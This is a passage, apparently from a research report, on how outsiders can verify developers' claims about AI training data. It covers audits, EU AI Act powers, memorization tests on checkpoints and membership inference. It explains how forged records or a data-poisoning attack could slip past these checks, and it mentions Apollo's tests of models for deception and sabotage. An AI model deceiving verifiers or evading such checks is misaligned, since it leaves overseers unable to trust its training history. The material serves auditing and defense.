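METR's first results show how much these terms matter. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended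 on the redacted evidence, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite redaction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written after reading a private version of the August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

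### Do the assessors test the records?

An assessor who reads a training log can find mistakes and contradictions in it, but can't tell whether the log describes the run that produced the model. That would take a test, such as replaying a segment of training or comparing the log with a hash published before training. The work described so far is closer to reading records than to testing them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

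METR compared some of Anthropic's figures with outside data. Scores for Anthropic's models had recently been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A comparison like this can show that a record needs explaining, but it can't confirm that the record is genuine.

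Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes an assessment that used something closer to a training record. In July 2026, Apollo compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with checkpoints from before its release. It tested their behavior for deception and sabotage, and did not check whether the declared training led from one checkpoint to the next. The same page lists an Apollo article titled "We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments."

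Reading records and questioning staff can still make lying harder. A developer hiding virology papers would need a false log and matching accounts from the engineers who prepared the data. An assessor who works in the building for weeks also has more chances to notice a dataset that nobody mentioned. But if only a few people know about the papers, fifteen interviews could easily include none of them.

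Embedded assessors could also replay randomly chosen segments on the company's own cluster and publish only the result. The company would need to save enough checkpoints and publish its hashes before training, and the assessor would need to make sure the replay software was genuine.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. Claims about training history can be an exception. Unlike the claim that a model is safe, which is hard to test, the claim that a corpus with one hash produced weights with another hash is either true or false.

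### What the EU can demand

The European Commission can demand records that a developer will not publish. It has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can require providers to hand over the technical documentation they must keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they are following the rules. Annex XI lists what the documentation must cover, including the training process, the computing power used, where the data came from, and how the provider selected and filtered it. The Commission could therefore ask a developer how it removed the virology papers.

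If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. For either purpose, it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention training logs or checkpoints by name.

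Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing such requests or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. But if the chance of catching a lie were only 1%, the expected fine would be at most about €6 million, and a lie worth more than that to the company would still be profitable on average.

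The Act exempts developers from the documentation duty when they release a model under a free and open-source licence with public weights and architecture, unless the model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. The developer in the virology example might therefore have no file to hand over. Other providers must describe their training, but the Act doesn't require them to save checkpoints or publish hashes before a run, so the Commission could ask for the records needed for a replay and find that the developer never kept them.

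## Memorization tests on a developer's checkpoints

Replaying a segment takes as much compute as training it, so a verifier can usually replay only a few, and a forger may make up the rest. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that takes so little compute that a verifier can run it on every segment. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, but this advantage fades. If a checkpoint shows no advantage on the data that supposedly came just before it, the developer may have made up that checkpoint.

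### The memorization score and its jump

For an example d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = average loss of W on validation data − loss of W on d

Validation data is text that the developer held back from training. A positive score means the model predicts d better than it predicts the validation data.

Some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has trained on it. A standard software licence, for example, would have a high score at every checkpoint. The verifier therefore also looks at the jump, which is how much the score rises from one checkpoint to the next:

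ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

The licence's high score largely cancels out, because it is high at both checkpoints.

Suppose a run has three segments, with a checkpoint after each. At checkpoint 2, the average loss is 3.60 on the validation data and 3.48 on the data from segment 2, so the average score for segment 2 is 0.12. The table shows hypothetical scores for an honest record and a forged one. In the forged case, the developer never trained on segment 2 and made checkpoint 2 by averaging the weights of checkpoints 1 and 3.

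| Data from | Honest: checkpoint 1 | Honest: checkpoint 2 | Honest: checkpoint 3 | Forged: checkpoint 1 | Forged: checkpoint 2 | Forged: checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Segment 2 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Segment 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

In the honest record, each segment's score is highest at the checkpoint saved right after it, so the highest scores form a diagonal. In the forged record, the score for segment 2 never rises. The made-up checkpoint also scores high on segment 3, which the model had supposedly not been trained on yet.

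### Checking the order of the data

The jump for a single document is noisy, so the verifier needs a sample. At each checkpoint, it finds the median jump for documents drawn from the whole training set, then counts how many documents from the declared segment have a jump above that median. If the segment had no special connection to the checkpoint, about half would. If 65 out of 100 do, the p-value is about 0.002. The verifier can combine the counts from all the checkpoints, so it needs only a few documents from each segment.

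This test completes the scheme in which a hash of the dataset determines the order of the data, because it shows whether the developer followed that order. It can identify which segment a document was in but not its position within it, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

### Bounding the amount of skipped data

A developer may also train on only part of a segment and claim to have used all of it. It might do this to save compute, or to make room for secret data without changing the total amount of training. Choi and colleagues also mention a developer who claims to have included safety-related data but left it out.

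To estimate how much the developer could have skipped, the verifier calculates the jump for a sample of validation examples and finds the cutoff below which the lowest 10% fall. It then works out what share of the claimed training examples fall below the same cutoff, and divides:

λ = share of claimed examples below the cutoff / share of validation examples below the cutoff

Skipped examples should behave like validation data, so about 10% of them will fall below the cutoff. Examples that the model trained on should rarely do so. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, and a is the share of the remaining examples that fall below the cutoff, then the share for the whole segment is

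(1 − κ) × a + κ × 10%

If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, at least κ × 10% of the claimed examples will fall below the cutoff, because 10% of the skipped examples do. λ is the share of claimed examples below the cutoff divided by 10%, so κ can be no larger than λ. For example, suppose that a, the share of trained-on examples that fall below the cutoff, is 1%. If the developer skipped half the segment, 5.5% of the claimed examples will fall below the cutoff and λ will be 55%. If the developer skipped nothing, λ will be 10%, and the verifier can conclude that at least 90% of the segment was used in training.

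A high λ doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, because λ is only an upper limit. The verifier should replay the segment to find out. λ can also be too low if the skipped examples are unlike the validation data. For example, if a developer skips documents that have near-copies elsewhere in the segment, the model will learn to predict them anyway.

Unlike the ranking Xia and colleagues use to choose which steps to replay, this test targets skipped data and doesn't rely on the trainer's own figures.

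### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues tested these ideas on the GPT-2 run described earlier and on three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI has published Pythia's checkpoints and the exact order of its training data.

In the GPT-2 run, the average score for each segment was highest at the next checkpoint and then fell gradually. This pattern disappeared when the researchers divided the data into segments using a different random order from the one used in training.

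The effect was visible with only 1% of the data, and sometimes with 0.1%. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size: the declared data at the checkpoints before and after the segment, the validation data, and random training data. Computing the loss on an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the compute used for training. Replaying any suspicious segments takes additional compute. The percentage could be lower for larger runs, because the test's precision depends mainly on the number of examples sampled, not the fraction of the segment they make up.

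The researchers then simulated three ways of falsifying a record.

In a glued record, the developer presents the start of one run and the end of another as a single run. The second run could have included secret data before the point where the two join. Choi and colleagues made such a record by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped there, which would prompt a verifier to replay the segment. The scores also revealed the join without any replay. In an honest run, a checkpoint still does slightly better on data from several segments earlier, but after the join this advantage disappeared for all data from before the join. To see this, the verifier has to test each segment on more checkpoints, and the 1.3% figure doesn't include those extra tests.

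The break in the scores appears because the second run was not trained on the declared early data. If a developer also trained the second run on that data, with virology papers mixed in, the scores might look normal. The verifier would then have to rely on the jump in the weights and on replay.

A forger can hide the jump in the weights by interpolating, which means inventing checkpoints along the straight line between the two runs. Choi and colleagues simulated this by training GPT-2 honestly up to the fifth checkpoint and interpolating from there to the final one. They could space the invented checkpoints so that the validation loss followed the same curve as in honest training. But the diagonal pattern was missing from the invented checkpoints, even with a 1% sample. It was also missing when they interpolated between the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the largest Pythia model they used.

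A forger might train each invented checkpoint briefly on the declared data to create the missing pattern. Choi and colleagues expect this to cause large weight changes that would be visible in a plot, but they don't report testing it. The memorization test shows that the model trained on at least some of the declared data shortly before the checkpoint, but not that the checkpoint came from the previous one, so a verifier still needs to replay some segments.

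For the third falsification, the researchers skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. With a 1% sample, λ was low for honest segments and consistently higher for segments with skipped data, even at 5%. At 50%, the jumps split into two groups, one for the examples the model had trained on and one for those it hadn't. λ also gave a tight limit for honest segments in the two larger Pythia models, but not in the smallest. For that model, a verifier would have to replay many honest segments to rule out skipping.

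### Why undeclared data stays hidden

The verifier can calculate scores only for text it has, so the test missed the data added to the GPT-2 run and did poorly at detecting added text in Liu and Sharma's comparison.

*OVIG* reports a similar failure on a larger model. The attacker in this paper pushes a model towards chosen wrong answers. When the attacker only had to pass a memorization test on ten-step segments, the attack succeeded for 86% of the targets, the same rate as with no check.

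A developer who swaps declared data for secret data runs more risk of being caught, because the verifier can test for the missing text, but the swap may be too small to notice. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, 250 steps used about 8.4 billion tokens. Swapping 1% of those tokens would make room for 8,400 virology papers of 10,000 tokens each. Choi and colleagues tested nothing smaller than 5%.

The verifier has a better chance if it already holds the papers. It could calculate their scores at every checkpoint and look for a point where many of the scores jump together. Such a jump would be evidence of undeclared training and would show roughly when it happened. This test would work only for papers the verifier thought to test, and only if the developer handed over a genuine checkpoint from soon after the model trained on them.

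### Evidence from larger models

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) measured almost the same thing as the average jump, on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. It took the change in the model's performance on a batch after training on it, then subtracted the change on validation data over the same period. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It measures the effect of training on the batch if performance on the two sets of text would otherwise have changed by the same amount on average. This reasoning gives the jump a firmer justification and shows why the validation data must be comparable to the training data. A developer free to choose the validation data could pick text that made the scores look normal.

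Lesci and colleagues found that larger models memorized more and forgot more slowly. The pattern was similar across model sizes, so a verifier might be able to use a small model to predict how strong the effect should be in a large one.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Train Once, Answer All*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens and inserted whole batches of new data at nine points during the run. They then compared its loss on those batches with that of a similar model that had never seen them. The loss on an inserted batch dropped sharply as soon as the model trained on it, and reached its lowest point about 25 steps later. They suspect the delay comes from momentum, which carries part of each update over into the following steps. The loss then gradually rose back to the level of the model that had never seen the batch.

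This confirms the effect the test relies on, but also suggests that the traces can fade completely. A verifier looking for a glued record needs traces from much earlier segments, so fast forgetting would make that check less reliable. Bordt and Pawelczyk think the speed of forgetting depends on model size and batch size, among other things.

Model size may matter less than it seems. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had more than 4,000 tokens per weight and the 1-billion-weight model had about 300. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) varied model size and tokens per weight separately. They measured the loss of finished models, with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights, on each batch of their training data. The models' advantage on the batches they had memorized best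 shrank as tokens per weight rose, but was similar across model sizes at the same number of tokens per weight. The high number of tokens per weight may therefore explain why the test worked so poorly on the smallest Pythia model.

That would make very large models easier to test, since they often have few tokens per weight. The largest *K2-Horizon* model had about 40 tokens per weight in pretraining, compared with about 70 for Choi and colleagues' GPT-2. Bergsma and colleagues also found that memorization grew stronger as they added experts to mixture-of-experts models, because each expert saw less of the data. But their mixture-of-experts experiments used a model based on their smallest one, so applying the result to a model with hundreds of billions of weights is a large extrapolation.

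### Where the signal weakens

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the last batches move the weights very little. In the smallest Pythia model, the jumps for training data and validation data overlapped closely at the last 18 checkpoints. In the model with 1 billion weights, the difference between them was still clear at the end of training.

Bergsma and colleagues explain this with the formula for AdamW, the optimizer that most language-model developers use. At every step, AdamW shrinks the existing weights slightly and adds a new update. The contribution of step i to the final weights is therefore proportional to

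cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, T is the last step, and λ is the weight decay, which controls the shrinking and is unrelated to the λ in the subtraction test. If the learning rate is close to zero at step i, cᵢ is too, and the model retains almost nothing from that step. Contributions from earlier steps fade because every later step multiplies them by a number slightly below one. With a learning rate of 0.0006 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 55% of a contribution remains after 10,000 steps. The advantage on the data can fade faster, because later training also changes which weights would suit that data best.

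In one of their runs, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak 70% of the way through training. The finished model did best on data from before the drop rather than on the data it had seen most recently. A verifier who expected the usual diagonal could wrongly suspect an honest developer of making up the last checkpoints.

Llama 3 is an example of how little a model may retain. Its developer, Meta, tried adding practice questions from a mathematics benchmark at the end of training, which helped the model with 8 billion weights but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final stage lasted only about three steps, with a learning rate that was already tiny and falling to zero. A memorization test would probably find no trace of those questions, even though Meta trained on them. To reduce this problem, the verifier can use the declared learning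 rates to predict where the signal should be weak, and replay those segments instead. Replay would also catch a developer who declared a false learning rate to explain away a missing signal.

Choi and colleagues also found that, with the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, λ for honest segments rose as the checkpoints got further apart, but was still only about 5% at a spacing of 5,000 steps. The *K2-Horizon* team usually kept one checkpoint per 5,000 steps too, but each step used far more data, so the Pythia result may not carry over. However, 5,000 steps were only about 1.1% of the team's largest pretraining run, compared with 3.5% of Pythia's, so the model may have had less time, relative to the whole run, to forget the start of each segment.

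Repeated data makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model may have already memorized a document on an earlier pass. The memorization effect was still visible when Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same data twice, in a different order each time. They caution that the test may need changes for models trained with many passes over a smaller dataset, as image models often are.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to check. Choi and colleagues' protocol excludes it, and the memorization score suits it poorly. The model writes its own attempts, so they may have low loss even before it trains on them, and training raises the loss on unsuccessful attempts by making them less likely. A verifier would need a different measure to tell whether the model was trained on the declared attempts.

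## Memorization tests on a finished model

If a developer publishes only a finished model, the verifier has no data order or checkpoints to compare. Anyone with a copy of a document can still look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on that document, a technique called membership inference. The publisher of the virology papers could try this on the "clean" model without the developer's help.

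### Telling training data from easy text

The simplest test picks a threshold and treats every document with a lower loss as training data. This mostly finds text that is easy to predict. Without checkpoints from before and after the model trained on a document, the publisher needs another comparison, such as a reference model that never trained on it. For a document d, it calculates

R(d) = average log-probability of d's tokens under the suspect model − the same average under the reference model

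A high R means the suspect model predicts the document better than the reference model does. LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, uses many reference models, some trained on the document and some not, and checks which group the suspect model resembles more.

Researchers usually report an attack's AUC, which is the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random non-training document. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For an accusation about one document, a more useful figure is the share of training documents the attack detects when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-training documents.

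### How well the attacks work

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave LiRA far more resources than a real accuser would have. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 reference models in each attack. When the models made one pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, with no steady trend as the models grew. In one attack, 287 of the 1,000 documents rated most likely to be in the training data were not in it. For many documents, the verdict could change with the random seed that set the order of the data.

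Attacks that need fewer resources do no better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) with public training data. They matched the two groups of documents on wording and, where they could, on date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68. Two attacks reached it, including one of the simplest, which compares the loss with how far a standard compression program can shrink the text. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, some AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, so a badly chosen comparison can matter more than the choice of attack. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found no attack significantly better than chance on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

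Weak results could mean that training leaves little trace or that the attacks miss it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, distinguished between these explanations with a randomized experiment. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. Then they repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents inserted. AI2's own model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it was a nearly perfect reference.

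Training once on a new document raised the probability that the model gave each of its tokens by about 2% on average. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than the document it was paired with. But other influences on the scores varied so much that the attack, which had an AUC of 0.767, detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the basic attack detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of the scientific papers. The rate for virology papers is probably closer to the rate for scientific papers.

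Even with a 1% false positive rate, more than 99% of a publisher's accusations at this detection rate would be false if one in 500 of the documents it tests was in the training data.

### Testing a whole collection

The publisher has a better chance if it tests whether the developer used its collection as a whole, because the noise in individual scores partly averages out. Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs a test would need for an 80% chance of detecting the inserted documents, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

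| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 with the best attack tested | Not reported |
| Checkpoint from just before the inserted data | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Model identical except for the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The publisher could download the checkpoint in the second row if the developer had released it, but would need the developer's recipe and data to train the model in the third row.

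The pairs also have to match closely. In the same experiment, training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting similar papers it had never trained on, and this gain was larger than the additional gain from training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, an error that testing more papers would not fix.

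### The missing false positive rate

In these experiments, researchers know which documents each model trained on, so they can count the false positives. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that an accuser facing a real company can't. The accuser would need to know

Pr(the test accuses the developer | the model trained without the document)

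where the probability covers the models that the developer might have produced from the rest of its data. To estimate it, the publisher would have to train many such models. It knows neither the rest of the data nor the full training procedure, and it probably couldn't afford the computation anyway.

Accusers therefore run the test on other documents that the suspect model can't have seen, and count how often it flags them. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Suppose a model that never trained on a certain paper still has a loss of 0 on it half the time, because of chance events in training, and a loss of 1 otherwise. On every other unseen paper, its loss is always 1. If the test flags any paper with a loss below 0.5, the accuser will see no false positives on the other papers, although the false positive rate for the first paper is 50%.

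Papers published after the developer collected its data may also differ from earlier ones because they cover new topics or mention recent events. The publisher could compare papers from just before and just after the cutoff date, which should be more alike. But the developer may have downloaded that journal a year before the cutoff. Neither group would then be in the training data, and the test would miss the older papers that were.

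Unpublished drafts may not solve this, because publishing a paper affects what other people write. The same problem applies to the example with 20 pairs of papers, where the p-value of 0.0002 relied on a similar comparison. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability. Similarly, a developer could remove every virology paper and still train on news stories and reviews that discuss the published ones. The model might then predict the published papers better than the unreleased ones, and the small p-value would be evidence of a real difference that training on the papers didn't cause.

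*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how an accused developer could demonstrate the problem in court by finding or making examples that closely resemble the disputed ones but that everyone agrees were not in the training data. If the accuser's test flags these too, a judge has little reason to trust it. In Rezaei and Liu's experiments, the false positive rate on such examples was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They conclude that the attacks are better at recognising a type of data than an exact record. A test with this limitation could not support a claim about one copyrighted paper, but it could still help a safety verifier who wants to know whether the model trained on hazardous virology at all.

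### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence that avoid these problems. The first uses a canary, a random string that the publisher hides in a document before putting it online. To test for it, the publisher ranks the real string among all the strings it could have chosen, according to the model's loss. If the real string has the k-th lowest loss out of N possibilities, then

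p ≤ k / N

For example, suppose the publisher hides a random nine-digit number in a paper's web page, so N is one billion. If the real number has the 20th lowest loss, p is at most 20 in a billion, or 2 × 10⁻⁸. Calculating a billion losses would take a lot of computation, so the publisher could instead compare the real number with 9,999 others drawn at random. If the real one has the lowest loss, p is 1 in 10,000.

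This calculation requires no knowledge of the developer's data or methods, because only 20 numbers can be in the top 20 for any model, and a publisher choosing at random had a 20 in a billion chance of picking one of them. The number must not influence anything else in the training data, so it should be meaningless and hidden from readers. The publisher should also publish a hash of the number in advance. Otherwise, the publisher could test the model first and then claim to have chosen a number with a low loss.

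Canaries can't help with papers already online without them. A developer's data-cleaning software might also remove hidden text, and a model may retain very little of a string that appeared once in its training data. The publisher can improve its chances by repeating the same string on many pages.

A watermark spreads the random choice throughout the text. The publisher uses a secret key to divide a language model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then has the model write or reword the text with a slight preference for green tokens. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference, which the publisher can detect by counting green tokens in its output. In one example, a passage has 28 green tokens, when about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

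Zhang and colleagues report that watermarks remain detectable when they cover only 5% of the training text. That is still a large share of a pretraining run for a single publisher to supply. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, it would be about 755 billion tokens, or 75 million virology papers of 10,000 tokens each. Watermarks therefore seem more practical for detecting fine-tuning on a small dataset. Authors may also object to having a program reword their papers.

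Extraction requires no preparation. The accuser looks for a prompt that makes the model reproduce a long passage of the document. If all plausible continuations are about equally likely, the false positive rate is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of those continuations. With 1,000 prompts and 10¹⁵ continuations, it would be at most about 10⁻¹². Nobody can count the continuations exactly, but a passage of 50 or more unpredictable tokens should have a vast number. The prompt must not contain the answer, and the passage should not be one that many other websites quote.

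Extraction is difficult because models rarely reproduce text they saw only once. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training documents that their attack had correctly placed in its top 1,000. Even for the easiest one, they estimate that an accuser would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### A test based on the order of the data

Most developers shuffle their training data, and the resulting random order can also be tested for later. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to check whether one model descends from another. Models tend to predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob's model is a modified copy of hers. If Bob started from her weights, his model should still show some of this difference between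 the text Alice used late and the text she used early.

Alice samples n passages from her training data. For each passage xᵢ, she notes the step tᵢ at which her model trained on it and measures its log-probability under Bob's model. The test statistic is

φ = ρ( log P_Bob(xᵢ), tᵢ )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if they are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

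If Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run, every other shuffle of her data was equally likely to produce a correlation this high. She could therefore shuffle the step numbers many times, recalculate φ, and count how often the result is at least as high as the real one. In practice, a standard formula gives the p-value directly:

t = φ √( (n − 2) / (1 − φ²) )

Alice gets a p-value by looking up t in a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A correlation of 0.01 among 10,000 passages gives a t of about 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is very weak evidence. The same correlation among a million passages gives a t of about 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. The real correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of passages.

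This avoids the false positive problem because Alice doesn't compare her data with documents from outside the training set. It doesn't matter if some passages are easier than others, or if Bob trained a separate model on the same public dataset in his own order. Tests that compare two models' answers can fail in the second case. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied such a test to two independently trained Pythia models and found that one model's answers were closer to the other's than to those of its own fine-tuned version.

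### What a reference model adds

Differences in how predictable the passages are don't bias the test, but they add noise that can hide a tiny correlation. Alice can reduce the noise by subtracting the log-probability under a reference model, as in membership inference:

φ_ref = ρ( log P_Bob(xᵢ) − log P_ref(xᵢ), tᵢ )

The reference model must be independent of Alice's data order. A poor reference weakens the test but doesn't make false accusations more likely. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared several references using 20 million tokens of text and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. The p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B, a model from a different family, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model of the same size trained on a different version of the dataset.

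### Results on Pythia and OLMo derivatives

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The original developers or other people had made these derivatives by methods including fine-tuning on demonstrations, training on human preferences, and averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

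The test failed most clearly on Pythia derivatives with 1.4 billion weights. Three of them had p-values above 10⁻⁵, and their loss on the original pretraining data had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. The researchers infer that Bob can escape detection only by making his model much worse. That may not deter someone who needs the model for one narrow task and doesn't care how well it predicts general web text.

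Extensive further training weakened the signal but did not remove it. One OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and a test using the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. A later OLMo version had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, and the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ with four times as much text.

Alice can test Bob's model without its weights if his online service reports token probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing 8 million short passages would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. If the service returns only text, Alice can estimate the probabilities from how often the model produces the right next token. On an OLMo model, a single attempt at each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

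She can also test text that Bob has published, without querying his model. She repeats the last part of her own model's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether Bob's text is more likely under her original model than under the retrained ones. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, the median p-value was about 0.001. The results varied widely between samples, and this version of the test gives only approximate p-values.

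### Whose records does the test need?

The test needs no records from Bob, but Alice must know the order in which she used her data. Few developers publish that order, so outsiders can run the test for families such as Pythia and OLMo but not for most open-weight models. If Alice doesn't want to release all her data, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that she disclose the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles, and let someone else repeat the test.

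That person would also need to know that the order is genuine. A dishonest Alice could measure the loss of Bob's model on each passage, sort the passages from highest loss to lowest, and present the result as her training order, which would produce a perfect correlation. The p-value is meaningful only if she fixed the order before she had access to Bob's model. A hash of the order, published at the time of training, would show that she did.

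A small p-value doesn't prove that Bob copied Alice's weights, either. If she had published her ordered dataset, he could have trained a new model on it in the same order. A verifier can distinguish these explanations by comparing the two models' weights. In the virology example, a match with an older model that had trained on the papers would be strong evidence against the developer's claim to have trained "from scratch", unless the developer could show that it had only reused the data order.

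### The mislabelled Pythia model

Kuditipudi and colleagues also found an apparent error in the documentation of a model that researchers often use to study training. EleutherAI trained two Pythia models of each size, one on the full Pile dataset and one on a copy with duplicate documents removed. The model's page, EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023), lists the copy without duplicates as the training data.

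For the later release of the model, the test gave a p-value of 0.91 for the order of the Pile without duplicates, which is no sign of a connection, and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the complete Pile. For an earlier release of the same model, the p-values were 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ for the version without duplicates and 0.73 for the complete one. The later release therefore almost certainly trained on the complete Pile, contrary to its documentation.

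*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a report on a researcher's personal website, checked this by repeating part of the training. The researcher started from the model's first checkpoint and trained it on each version of the data. In the setup closest to the original, training on the complete Pile produced weights at a distance of 2.36 from the published ones, compared with 2.63 for the version without duplicates. In a control experiment with a 70-million-weight model that had no suspected error, the version without duplicates came closer, as expected. The researcher had fewer processors than EleutherAI and couldn't reproduce the weights exactly, and so called the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". In this case, the order test on the finished weights gave a much clearer answer than the inexact replay.

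The researcher also found that files published as the complete-Pile model contained copies or near-copies of the mislabelled model's weights. EleutherAI was fixing the files at the time of the report. So the cause may have been a mistake in uploading rather than in training, and the order test can't distinguish between the two.

An error like this can also spoil other research. *CheckMIABench* used documents' positions in the deduplicated data to decide which ones a Pythia model had already been trained on. If its 2.8-billion-weight model was the mislabelled one, many of those decisions were wrong, and we can learn little from the attacks' failure on that model.

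### When a test finds nothing

A canary with a tiny p-value or a long extracted passage can establish that a model trained on certain text. A negative result is much weaker evidence that it did not. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular virology paper was in the training data. It runs Banaei and colleagues' basic attack, which detects 3.8% of such documents and wrongly flags 1% of others, and the result is negative. The probability that the model trained on the paper falls only to

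0.962 / (0.962 + 0.99) ≈ 49%

A test on 13 well-matched pairs is more informative. If the test has an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false positive rate, a negative result would lower a 50% suspicion to about 17%. But this assumes a reference model that the verifier is unlikely to have, and a negative result with a weaker one would leave more doubt.

The traces also fade. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted early in the run had lost at least 79% of their measured peak effect by the end. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left 89% of the remaining average effect. A developer may also weaken the traces without meaning to hide anything. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that common methods for preventing overfitting removed much of LiRA's advantage without making the models less useful.

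A negative result is more meaningful when the test is for repeated text. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers eight times, their attack detected 79% of them at a 1% false positive rate, though this estimate rests on only about 100 pairs. A negative result from an equally good test would therefore be fair evidence against heavy repetition of a paper, but weak evidence against a single use.

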